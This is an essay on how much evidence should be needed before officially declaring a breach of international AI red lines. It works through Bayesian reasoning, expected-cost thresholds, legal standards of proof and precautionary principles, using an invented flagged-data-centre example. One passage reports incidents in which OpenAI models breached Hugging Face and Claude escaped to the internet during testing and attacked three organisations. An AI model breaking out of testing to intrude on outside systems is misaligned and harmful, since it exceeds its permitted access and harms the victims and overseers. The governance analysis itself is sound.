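# How sure must we be before declaring an AI breach? Error costs, stakes and the threshold for a finding

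## What a breach finding is, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that the parties judge too dangerous to permit. A breach finding is an official declaration, by a state or an international body, that somebody crossed one. The evidence for a finding will rarely be complete. A forbidden training run leaves traces in power consumption and chip logs, but so do many lawful activities, and a developer hiding a forbidden run will try to make its traces look ordinary. Whoever makes the finding therefore has to decide how sure they must be. The harder question is whether they should accept weaker evidence when the prohibited behaviour is catastrophic than when it is minor, or insist on stronger evidence.

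### What the proposed red lines look like

Red lines can restrict how people use AI or how AI systems behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives mass surveillance of public spaces as an example of a forbidden use. Nobody may use a system for that purpose, even if the system is capable of it. A ban on a behaviour means the system must be designed to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them; the essay's example is help with a biological weapon. When someone alleges a breach, this distinction affects whether the accused is the operator who misused a system or the developer whose system did something that perhaps nobody intended.

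In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a council on the future of AI listed nine behaviours that could be prohibited. These include an AI copying itself without human involvement, breaking into computer systems, and advising on weapons of mass destruction. The group wanted each red line to be measurable, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere, but conceded that some of the nine don't fully meet these criteria. For instance, whether advice on a weapon is real help depends on what the person asking already knew.

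When an agreement's terms are vague, both sides may agree on exactly what a system did and still disagree about whether the agreement forbids it. More evidence cannot settle that dispute. The OECD.AI essay treats "power-seeking" as its hard case, because it is unclear whether the term covers a system that looks for extra computing power to finish a harmless task. It treats self-replication as an easier case because it involves identifiable actions. The essay proposes defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. That work falls to the agreement's drafters, because a rule about how confident the adjudicator must be helps only with doubt about the facts.

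Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) starts from human rights law and reserves the term for harms so tied to a system's purpose that no safeguard would be enough, such as biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. Governments are often the likely offenders in such cases, so a breach finding could easily be one state's accusation against another.

Much of this literature focuses on proof before deployment. The OECD.AI essay proposes that developers demonstrate in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show a very low probability of failure before switching it on. Under such a regime, a developer who fails to show this cannot deploy, so the regulator need not find any wrongdoing. Breach findings are needed when a system misbehaves after approval or a developer never asks for approval.

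### What a finding adds to a suspicion

An intelligence agency may think there is a one in four chance that a rival has run a forbidden experiment, and it can revise that to one in ten next week without harming anyone outside the agency. A breach finding, by contrast, is public and names the accused. It is also yes or no, so a body that is 60% sure issues the same declaration as one that is 99% sure. Other governments may rely on the finding to impose sanctions or to stop complying with the agreement themselves. The body that issued it cannot quietly withdraw it, because its credibility in later cases depends on having been right in this one.

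After an authority privately suspects a breach and before it publicly declares one, there is usually a stage when it asks questions without yet alleging anything. The European Commission is at that stage now.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding global treaty sets AI red lines, and no international body has the job of ruling on a breach. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 with backing from more than 200 prominent figures, asked governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026. As of 6 December, that deadline is less than four weeks away.

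There has been movement short of a treaty. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month more than 27 heads of state and government signed a call for AI to remain under human control. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) (RSI is "recursive self-improvement", or AI that improves itself) welcomed that call and urged governments to start negotiating international limits and an authority able to verify them. Its signatories complained that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits.

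The United States has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee in each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no penalties, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody had announced any way to enforce it.

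The accord now has deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. This is more than there was in September, but it is still far from adjudication, because an auditor who concluded that a company's controls had failed would report to that company's own board.

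*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments would also create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. That sounds like a channel for reporting one's own accidents, which is useful but different from a forum for accusing the other side. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

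The closest thing to a live case is in Brussels. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Breaking into computer systems is on the World Economic Forum list. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission's AI Office has held the enforcement powers since 2 August.

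That process could end in an official declaration of wrongdoing and a penalty, which nothing in the American accord can do. But it is an awkward test of how much certainty a finding needs, because the companies themselves reported the break-ins and hardly anyone doubts that they happened. The dispute is about the law. The Act exempts research, the incidents took place during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's powers cover them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. There may also be factual disputes over how well each company assessed the risks beforehand. But the evidence is harder to judge when the accused says that nothing happened.

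### False findings and missed breaches

When the facts are in doubt, a decision about a breach can be wrong in two ways. A false finding, or false positive, is a breach finding against a party that complied. A missed breach, or false negative, is a real breach for which nobody makes a finding. Some missed breaches go unnoticed. In others, an official had good reason to suspect a breach but decided the evidence was not enough for a finding.

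The threshold is the lowest probability of a breach at which a body makes a finding or takes a lesser step, such as demanding an inspection. If the evidence stays the same, lowering the threshold can turn missed breaches into correct findings, but it also leads to more false findings. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but the adjudicator can use only the evidence available at the time.

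Some people who work on red lines already worry that the threshold could be too high. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed session in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. Harm from psychological manipulation by AI systems is often delayed and varies from person to person, and several participants argued that the industry's insistence on "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could mean some harms are never addressed. They may well be right about manipulation, but their argument doesn't show how many innocent developers would be wrongly found in breach under a laxer standard, and we can't weigh the two kinds of error without some idea of that number.

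The posterior probability is the probability of a breach given the evidence, and it is the figure to compare with the threshold. We calculate it from the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the probability of a breach before anyone considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a breach than if there was none.

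### A flagged data centre

Suppose a group of states allows training runs above a fixed computing limit only if the developer declares them first. The London participants discussed a similar rule, with mandatory disclosure of large AI workloads and record-keeping by companies that rent out computing power. They also noted that more efficient algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing, so a fixed limit becomes a poorer measure of danger over time. The rule is a useful example here because the only thing to dispute is whether an undeclared run above the limit took place.

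A monitor watches data centres for signs of such runs, and one day it flags an anomaly at a site whose operator has declared nothing. There might be an innocent explanation, perhaps a big scientific simulation or a faulty meter. Three figures are needed, all of them invented for illustration:

- The base rate is 2%. Of every 100 sites, two are hiding a forbidden run in the period under review.
- The detection probability, the chance that the monitor flags a real breach, is 90%.
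- The false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a party that complied, is 5%.

A flagged operator is about 27% likely to be guilty, even though the monitor flags 90% of sites that are hiding a run. Among 1,000 sites, 20 are hiding a run, and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 compliant sites, which is 49, so 18 of the 67 flagged sites are hiding a run.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
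| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding a run | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The monitor raises 67 flags, and 18 of them are right. The posterior probability is 18/67, or about 27%. The same result comes straight from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

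The flag was useful evidence, since it raised the probability of a breach from 2% to 27%. But compliant sites outnumber guilty ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate still produces more false flags than correct ones, even though most guilty sites are flagged.

Working in odds is often quicker. The base rate of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio of the flag is 90% divided by 5%, which is 18. Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 49, which is 27% again. Odds also make it easy to calculate how much evidence a threshold requires. To reach 50% from a base rate of 2%, the adjudicator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49. To reach 95%, the ratio must be 931. A second flag as strong as the first would bring the probability to about 87% if the two are independent, but they may not be, because a simulation that sets off a power meter could also set off a heat sensor.

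The base rate is harder to trust than the other inputs. Engineers can estimate a monitor's error rates by testing it, but an agreement in its first year has no history of breaches to count. Suppose two analysts trust the monitor equally, but one thinks 0.5% of sites are cheating and the other thinks 20% are. When the monitor flags a site, the first correctly calculates an 8% chance that the site is cheating, and the second correctly calculates 82%. Rival states could easily disagree that much about each other's honesty.

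Even if everyone agrees on the 2%, the difficulty remains. A body with a threshold of 25% would declare a breach at every flag, making 18 correct findings and publicly accusing 49 operators who had done nothing wrong. A body with a threshold of 30% would never make a finding on a flag alone, so all 20 forbidden runs would go ahead without a finding. Neither body would make a finding on the two runs that the monitor failed to flag, because the probability of a breach at an unflagged site is about 0.2%, and no reasonable threshold is that low.

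Should 27% be enough, then? It would be a strange basis for a fine over late paperwork. If the hidden run might produce a system that its developers cannot control, ignoring a better than one in four chance seems strange as well. There are four main positions on what to do about this:

- The threshold should fall as the prohibited behaviour becomes more dangerous, because a missed breach then costs more relative to a false finding, and a simple formula turns that ratio of costs into a threshold.
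- The threshold should fall as a precaution, because when the harm could be irreversible it is reckless to wait for good evidence, or even for trustworthy probabilities.
- The threshold should rise, because a grave accusation does grave damage if it is false, and so needs stronger proof than a minor one.
- The threshold for a finding should stay where it is while the response varies, so that a 27% chance of something terrible justifies urgent questions or an inspection, but no declaration of guilt.

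## The expected-cost argument for lowering the threshold

The simplest case for a lower threshold compares what the two kinds of mistake would cost. A body looking at the flagged data centre must either declare a breach or stay silent, and the operator either hid a run or didn't. That makes four possible outcomes:

| | Operator breached | Operator complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body declares a breach | Correct finding | False finding |
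| Body stays silent | Missed breach | Correct silence |

Let p be the posterior probability of a breach. M is how much worse a missed breach is than a correct finding, and F is how much worse a false finding is than a correct silence. Each is the difference in loss between two outcomes in the same column of the table.

If the body stays silent, it loses M with probability p, an expected cost of p × M. If it declares, it loses F with probability 1 − p, an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It should declare when silence has the higher expected cost:

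p × M > (1 − p) × F

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (F + M) > F, and so:

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the error-cost ratio, M/F, because F/(F + M) equals 1/(1 + M/F), so nobody has to put a dollar value on either mistake. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 25% if a missed breach is three times as bad as a false finding, and 75% if a false finding is three times as bad as a missed breach.

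M is only the part of the breach's harm that a finding would avert. If a forbidden run would do 10,000 units of damage and a finding has a one in ten chance of stopping it, M is 1,000. When the developer has already trained the system and copied it abroad, a finding may avert very little, so M could be small even though the breach was a catastrophe.

### Kaplan's rule for juries

The legal scholar John Kaplan brought the formula into law with a 1968 article in the *Stanford Law Review* that applied decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, to trials. In his version, as given in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* (2012), a jury should convict when P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di. Here P is the probability of guilt, Dg is the disutility (roughly, the badness) of acquitting a guilty person, and Di is the disutility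 of convicting an innocent one. Solving for P gives a threshold of 1/(1 + Dg/Di), which is the same as the one above, with Dg as M and Di as F.

Kaplan accepted that jurors want their verdict to match what happened. But they can always be wrong, and they may mind one kind of error more than the other. He concluded that in a rational system the probability of guilt needed to convict would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. The claim that catastrophic AI red lines deserve a lower threshold than minor ones has the same form.

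In criminal law, though, the formula has tended to justify a high standard of proof. Ligertwood (1976), in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, calculates that someone who thinks convicting the innocent is ten times as bad as acquitting the guilty should set the threshold at 10/11, or 91%. A British law reform committee had held that convicting the guilty matters to the public as much as acquitting the innocent, and on that view the threshold drops to 50%. In 1970 Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court, crediting Kaplan, argued that a standard of proof should reflect how bad each error is, and used the idea to explain why criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

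Tribe (1971) set out the model in *Trial by Mathematics* in order to attack it, and his worked example shows where figures for F and M might come from. A juror assigns a value of 1 to the best outcome, convicting a guilty person, and 0 to the worst, convicting an innocent person. The juror then values the other two outcomes by comparing them with gambles between the best and the worst. If acquitting an innocent person seems exactly as good as a two in three chance of the best outcome and a one in three chance of the worst, its value is 2/3. Suppose the same method gives acquitting a guilty person a value of 1/2. Then F is 2/3 − 0, or 2/3, and M is 1 − 1/2, or 1/2. The threshold is 4/7, about 57%, which many people would find alarmingly low for a criminal conviction.

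### What the rule recommends at the data centre

If a missed breach is 10 times as bad as a false finding, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The flagged site, at 27%, is well above both.

Declaring a breach at all 67 flagged sites costs 49 units, one for each compliant operator. Declaring none misses the 18 hidden runs, which costs 180 units if M is 10 and 18,000 if M is 1,000.

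The body doesn't need exact figures to reach this answer. At a posterior of 27%, declaring a breach and staying silent have equal expected costs when M is 49/18 times F, or about 2.7F. By this rule, anyone who thinks that missing a forbidden run is at least three times as bad as accusing a compliant operator should declare a breach. People who disagree about whether M is 10 or 1,000 can therefore still agree on what to do, which is a strength of the approach.

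It also has a consequence that its supporters may not like. If M is 1,000, the threshold of 0.1% is below the base rate of 2%, so the rule recommends declaring a breach at every one of the 1,000 sites before anybody has switched on a monitor. Here are the costs of three policies, with F at 1 unit throughout:

| Policy | False findings | Missed breaches | Total cost if M = 10 | Total cost if M = 1,000 |
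| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never declare | 0 | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Declare at flagged sites | 49 | 2 | 69 | 2,049 |
| Declare at every site | 980 | 0 | 980 | 980 |

When M is 10, declaring a breach only at flagged sites has by far the lowest expected cost. When M is 1,000, the two breaches the monitor misses are so costly that accusing everyone has a lower expected cost.

The arithmetic is correct, so if the result is absurd, one of the inputs must be wrong. The most likely error is the assumption that each false finding does 1 unit of harm, however many the body has already made. After a few dozen false accusations, nobody would believe the next one. M would shrink too, because a finding prevents no harm if other governments ignore it. The formula is designed for a single decision, and it becomes unreliable when the same body applies a very low threshold repeatedly.

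### How strong the evidence has to be

The threshold also fixes how strong the evidence must be. A posterior above F/(F + M) is the same thing as odds above F to M so, by the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the evidence is strong enough when:

likelihood ratio > threshold odds / base-rate odds

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives this rule for decisions such as licensing a nuclear plant or approving a drug, and writes it as the odds against the act being harmful multiplied by Loss/Gain. Loss is the harm done by prohibiting something harmless, and Gain is the benefit of prohibiting something harmful. These correspond to F and M.

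Kaplow's medical example shows how much the stakes can change the strength of evidence required. A patient has a 20% chance of a fatal illness, so the odds against it are 4 to 1, and the only test is uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. If treating a healthy patient does a hundredth of the harm that treating a sick one prevents, the required likelihood ratio is 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. The test's ratio exceeds this, so the doctor should treat even though the test is uninformative. In a second example, the stakes raise the requirement. An activity is 80% likely to be harmful before anyone looks at the evidence, but prohibiting it by mistake does 100 times as much harm as prohibiting it correctly prevents. The required ratio is 0.25 × 100, or 25, so even fairly powerful evidence, with a ratio of 10, is too weak.

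For AI red lines, the base rate matters as much as the stakes. This table gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed:

| Base rate | M = F (threshold 50%) | M = 10F (threshold 9%) | M = 1,000F (threshold 0.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 49 | 4.9 | 0.049 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 10,000 | 100 |

The monitor's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. At a base rate of 2%, the flag raises the probability of a breach well above a threshold of 9%. If only one site in 1,000 is hiding a run, the same flag raises the probability to just 1.8%, and the adjudicator would need evidence more than five times as strong to reach 9%. For a breach that occurs at one site in 100,000, even a threshold of 0.1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 100.

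A low threshold can therefore go with a demanding standard of evidence. If missing one behaviour would do 100 times as much harm as missing another, but the odds that anybody is doing it are 100 times lower, both require equally strong evidence. This may well apply to AI, because few developers are likely to be able to build the most dangerous systems, and fewer still would choose to. Lowering the threshold for a catastrophic but rare breach does not justify acting on a rumour.

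A likelihood ratio below 1 means the evidence points towards innocence, so where the table's figure is below 1, the rule can find a breach even when the evidence favours the operator. If the monitor doesn't flag the data centre, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 95%, or about 0.11. With M at 1,000 and a base rate of 2%, the rule requires only 0.049, so it finds a breach whether or not the monitor flags the site, as in the earlier accuse-everybody result.

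Kaplow also uses the rule to criticise fixed standards of proof. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a 50% threshold, and Kaplow points out that when the decision governs future conduct, this assumes both mistakes are equally bad. By the same reasoning, an adjudicator who insists on 75% treats a false finding as three times as bad as a missed breach, and one who insists on 95% treats it as 19 times as bad. Some people would defend that last ratio for a burglary, but it is much harder to defend for a hidden run that might produce a system nobody can control. Anyone who wants a 95% threshold there has to either defend the ratio or reject the formula.

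Kaplow applies this version of the rule only to decisions that control future conduct, and derives a different one for cases where the prospect of a penalty affects what people do beforehand. A breach finding is meant both to control future conduct and to deter violations. This version fits best when the forbidden training run is still going on, or when the system it produced can still be controlled.

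### Declaring something that is probably false

Whenever a missed breach does more harm than a false finding, the threshold is below 50%. The body may then have to declare a breach that it thinks probably didn't happen, and this would happen routinely at the flagged data centres.

Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, accepts the decision-theoretic framework but regards such cases as a problem for it, because a judge should not find someone guilty while believing that the person is more likely innocent. Günther avoids the problem by allowing the judge only two aims, giving people the punishment they deserve and sparing them punishment they don't. A false conviction is then always worse than a false acquittal, because it fails to do justice and also punishes an innocent person, so the threshold stays above 50%.

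The restriction excludes deterrence and the prevention of further crimes. That is a reasonable view of a criminal trial, but prevention is the main reason for having AI red lines, so Günther's solution doesn't transfer easily. The worry behind it still applies to breach findings. Food companies can recall products that are probably safe without being accused of lying, because a recall is only a precaution. But a breach finding asserts that a named party broke an agreement. A body that asserted this when it thought a breach was only 9% likely would be saying something it believed to be false, and I expect other governments would notice fairly soon.

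### Two misreadings of Blackstone

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Lawyers have long turned this remark into a threshold for conviction. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) quotes an American judge who reasoned in 1978 that Blackstone would have put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at somewhat more than 90%. The usual calculation takes ten to one as the required odds of guilt, which gives a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

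*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that deriving a 91% threshold from Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio is a mistake if he meant the ratio of errors a court should make. A 91% threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well the court tells the guilty from the innocent and how many of the accused are guilty.

An invented example shows why. A tribunal with a 91% threshold hears 1,000 cases, and half of the accused committed a breach. Its only evidence is a test that detects 99% of breaches and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. A positive result puts the probability of a breach at 95%, so the tribunal makes a finding whenever the test is positive. It misses 5 breaches and makes 25 false findings. If the test instead detects only 50% of breaches but has a false-alarm rate of 1%, a positive result puts the probability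 at 98%, and the tribunal misses 250 breaches and makes 5 false findings. The threshold is the same in both cases, but the ratio of missed breaches to false findings rises from 1:5 to 50:1.

If the probabilities are accurate, a 91% threshold ensures that no more than about 9% of findings are false, but it does not limit how many breaches the tribunal misses.

An official arguing for a low threshold could make the same mistake in reverse, by promising to tolerate ten false findings for each missed breach and concluding that the threshold should be 1/11. At the data centres, that threshold produces 49 false findings and 2 missed breaches, or nearly 25 to 1. DeKay advises giving up the desired error ratio and keeping the threshold, because the threshold follows from the costs.

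The other misreading treats Blackstone's ratio as a statement about harm, so that one wrongful conviction must be ten times as bad as one wrongful acquittal. Pi and colleagues come close to this when they read judges' remarks about ten guilty men as estimates of social cost and propose calculating the standard of proof from them. But we can't infer how bad a single error is from a willingness to trade ten errors for one alone, because ten errors may be more or less than ten times as bad as one.

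Suppose an official considers ten false findings as bad as one missed breach. A single false finding does 1 unit of harm, but ten would wreck the tribunal's reputation and do 50 units in total. The missed breach must then also do 50 units of harm, so M/F is 50 and the threshold for an isolated finding is about 2%. Taking the ten-to-one trade to mean that M/F is 10 would have given a threshold of 9%.

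Calling one outcome "ten times as bad" as another is also problematic, because utility, the measure of value in decision theory, has no natural zero. DeKay compares it to temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius looks like twice ten degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. The gap between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and this is also true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. This is why the derivation defined F and M as differences between outcomes.

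### Who estimates the costs

Tribe's objections to Kaplan's model are mostly about these inputs. One is that the cost of a false conviction depends on how the court reached it. Convicting an innocent person whose guilt seemed virtually certain is a misfortune, but convicting one when the probability of guilt was just over 57% looks like a willingness to sacrifice people. F would then depend on p, and Tribe thought there might be no single threshold.

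DeKay answers the mathematical part of this. If both costs change in a straight line as the probability of guilt rises, there is still exactly one threshold. The net benefit of convicting is then a parabola that is negative when guilt is impossible and positive when it is certain, so it crosses zero only once between those points. But the threshold may move. If M is 10 and F falls steadily from 2 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, the threshold is about 16% instead of 9%. That is a large correction, but 27% is still above the new threshold.

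Deciding whose costs count is harder. Ligertwood describes a man charged with one burglary during a spate of them. He has a bad record, no job and no family to support, so a juror might put the cost of wrongly convicting him very low and the cost of wrongly freeing him very high. Under the formula, slight evidence would then be enough to convict him. Ligertwood replies that criminal courts have never allowed juries to do this, and Kaplan too thought it undesirable for jurors to require less proof because a defendant had earlier convictions. A similar calculation about red lines would permit weaker evidence against an unpopular state than against a popular one. A state that expected to gain from a false finding against its rival could have a negative F, and the formula would then justify an accusation whatever the evidence.

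Tribe would have lawmakers weigh the costs in advance, for trials in general, so that jurors don't weigh them with a particular defendant in view. Similarly, the drafters of an AI agreement would fix F and M before anyone knew who would be accused.

The drafters would still have trouble estimating the costs. Connolly (1987), in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*, reports that the threshold people give when asked directly how sure a juror should be is quite different from the one implied by the values they assign to the four outcomes. Laudan and Saunders (2009), in *Re-thinking the Criminal Standard of Proof*, found that legal scholars still disagreed about those values after more than half a century of work. Estimates of M will be much rougher, because criminal courts have seen many wrongful convictions and acquittals, but nobody has seen the worst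 breach of an AI red line. At 27%, however, the drafters would need to agree only that M is more than about three times F.

### The premise that lowers the threshold

The formula favours a low threshold for dangerous behaviour only if we add the premise that M grows with the stakes while F stays fixed.

The argument first assumes that missing a breach does more harm when the behaviour is more dangerous, which is plausible as long as a finding can still avert some of the harm. Failing to detect a late declaration leaves a gap in a register, while failing to detect a run that produces an uncontrollable system could kill a great many people. The argument also assumes that a falsely accused operator loses much the same things in either case, such as a halted project, some customers and its reputation. If so, the threshold falls towards zero as the behaviour becomes more dangerous, because the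 harm from a false finding is limited while the possible harm from a missed breach has no obvious limit.

But if F and M both rise tenfold, the threshold doesn't move, and if F rises faster than M, it rises. Günther assumes that the cost of a false conviction grows with the sentence, while the cost of a false acquittal stays fixed because it punishes nobody. This is the opposite of the assumption that supports a lower threshold. With illustrative figures based on Dutch sentencing law, the threshold rises from about 57% for a theft to 91% for a murder.

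## The precautionary argument for acting on weak evidence

The expected-cost argument needs a probability of a breach, and under a new agreement there may be none that anybody trusts. The two analysts who gave probabilities of 8% and 82% for the same flagged data centre had no way to settle their disagreement. The precautionary argument is meant for this situation. Its supporters say that when a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible, an adjudicator shouldn't wait for good probabilities and may act on evidence too weak for an ordinary charge.

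The precautionary argument comes from environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement of 1998, from about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, went further. It created a duty to take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.

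### The parts of a precautionary principle

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that statements like these all have a damage condition (how bad the harm must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence must connect the activity with the harm) and a remedy. He also described an extreme version, the catastrophe principle, in which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify the remedy.

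| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | A threat, with cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures |
| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Whatever precaution would prevent it |
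| Precautionary breach finding | Crossing a catastrophic red line | Weak evidence of a breach | A public declaration that the accused broke the agreement |

Anyone who calls for a "precautionary" breach finding has to specify a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The damage condition is easy to specify because the drafters chose the red lines for their danger. The knowledge condition is the evidence threshold itself, so calling the finding precautionary doesn't settle how low that threshold should be. The remedy is unusual because a breach finding accuses someone, unlike a food recall or the usual environmental precautions, such as banning a product or postponing a project.

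### Choosing the least bad worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to turn precaution into a usable rule, which he called the core precautionary principle. It starts from maximin, the policy of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At the data centre, maximin means declaring a breach whenever the harm of a missed breach (M) is larger than the harm of a false finding (F), whatever the evidence. If M were 1% larger than F, a body following maximin would accuse all 1,000 operators. Under the expected-cost rule, it would accuse them all only if M were several hundred times F.

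Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. He takes three conditions for its use from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, or has good reason to discount them heavily.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the decision-maker could hardly accept.
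- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The third condition holds because staying silent would be hard to accept if a hidden run might produce an uncontrollable system. Whether the second holds depends on who is accused, since staying silent avoids a loss of at most F. That loss is small compared with M if the accused is a company that the treaty body can compensate, but too large to ignore if it is a nuclear-armed state that might leave the agreement in response.

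The condition about probabilities is harder to meet than it looks. At the data centre, only the base rate is in dispute. The probability of a breach ranges from 8% to 82%, which is wide but still informative, and maximin discards it. A less drastic rule keeps the range and judges each option at whichever probability is worst for it. With F at 1 and M at 10, the expected loss is up to 0.82 × 10, or 8.2, for silence and up to 0.92 × 1, or 0.92, for a declaration, so the body should declare. With a range this wide, though, the rule gives nearly the same result as maximin, because it favours a declaration once M is more than about 1.1 times F. A government could widen the range further by hiring an analyst who assumes a higher base rate.

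*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match them better, and that ranking principles from weak to strong makes little sense. If so, lowering the threshold for a finding is only one of many ways an adjudicator can be careful.

### Sunstein's reasons for guarding against catastrophe

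*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends precautions against worst-case scenarios on three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians may delay without justification when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future. Third, risk, where we can assign probabilities to the outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where we can't.

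The first two grounds concern bias, and they fit breach findings fairly well. An official who accuses a powerful state faces a diplomatic row right away, while the harm from a missed breach may come years later under a successor, so the official will probably make too few findings. Estimating M properly and then applying the expected-cost rule would correct this, so these two grounds don't need a separate principle. Only the distinction between risk and uncertainty gives a reason to go beyond that rule.

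*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to the worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known.

Risk-avoidance can roughly halve the threshold. Suppose a correct decision causes no loss, and a cautious body squares the chance of the better outcome under each option. At the flagged site, the 73% chance that silence is harmless then counts as only 53%, and the missed breach gets the other 47%. The threshold falls from about 9% to about 5% when M is 10, and from about 0.1% to about 0.05% when M is 1,000. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and a more fearful body could use a higher power. Unlike maximin, this kind of caution still lets the evidence affect the decision.

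### Keeping options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a different argument, based on the irreversible harm that developing wild land can cause. A planner who floods a valley can't change course after learning what it was worth, but leaving it alone keeps the option of building there later.

Suppose a dam is worth 60 if work starts this year and 50 if it starts next year. The untouched valley is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and a survey will show which by next year. A planner choosing only between building now and keeping the valley for ever would build, because building yields 60 and the valley yields 50 on average. A planner who waits for the survey will keep the valley if it is worth 100, and otherwise build for 50. Waiting therefore yields 75 on average, which makes it the best option.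 Without the survey, waiting would yield only 50. The difference of 25 is the quasi-option value, the value of being able to use information that arrives later.

According to an OECD text on cost–benefit analysis, this reasoning applies only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present. If the survey were never going to happen, the planner should build at once. Sunstein applies the idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

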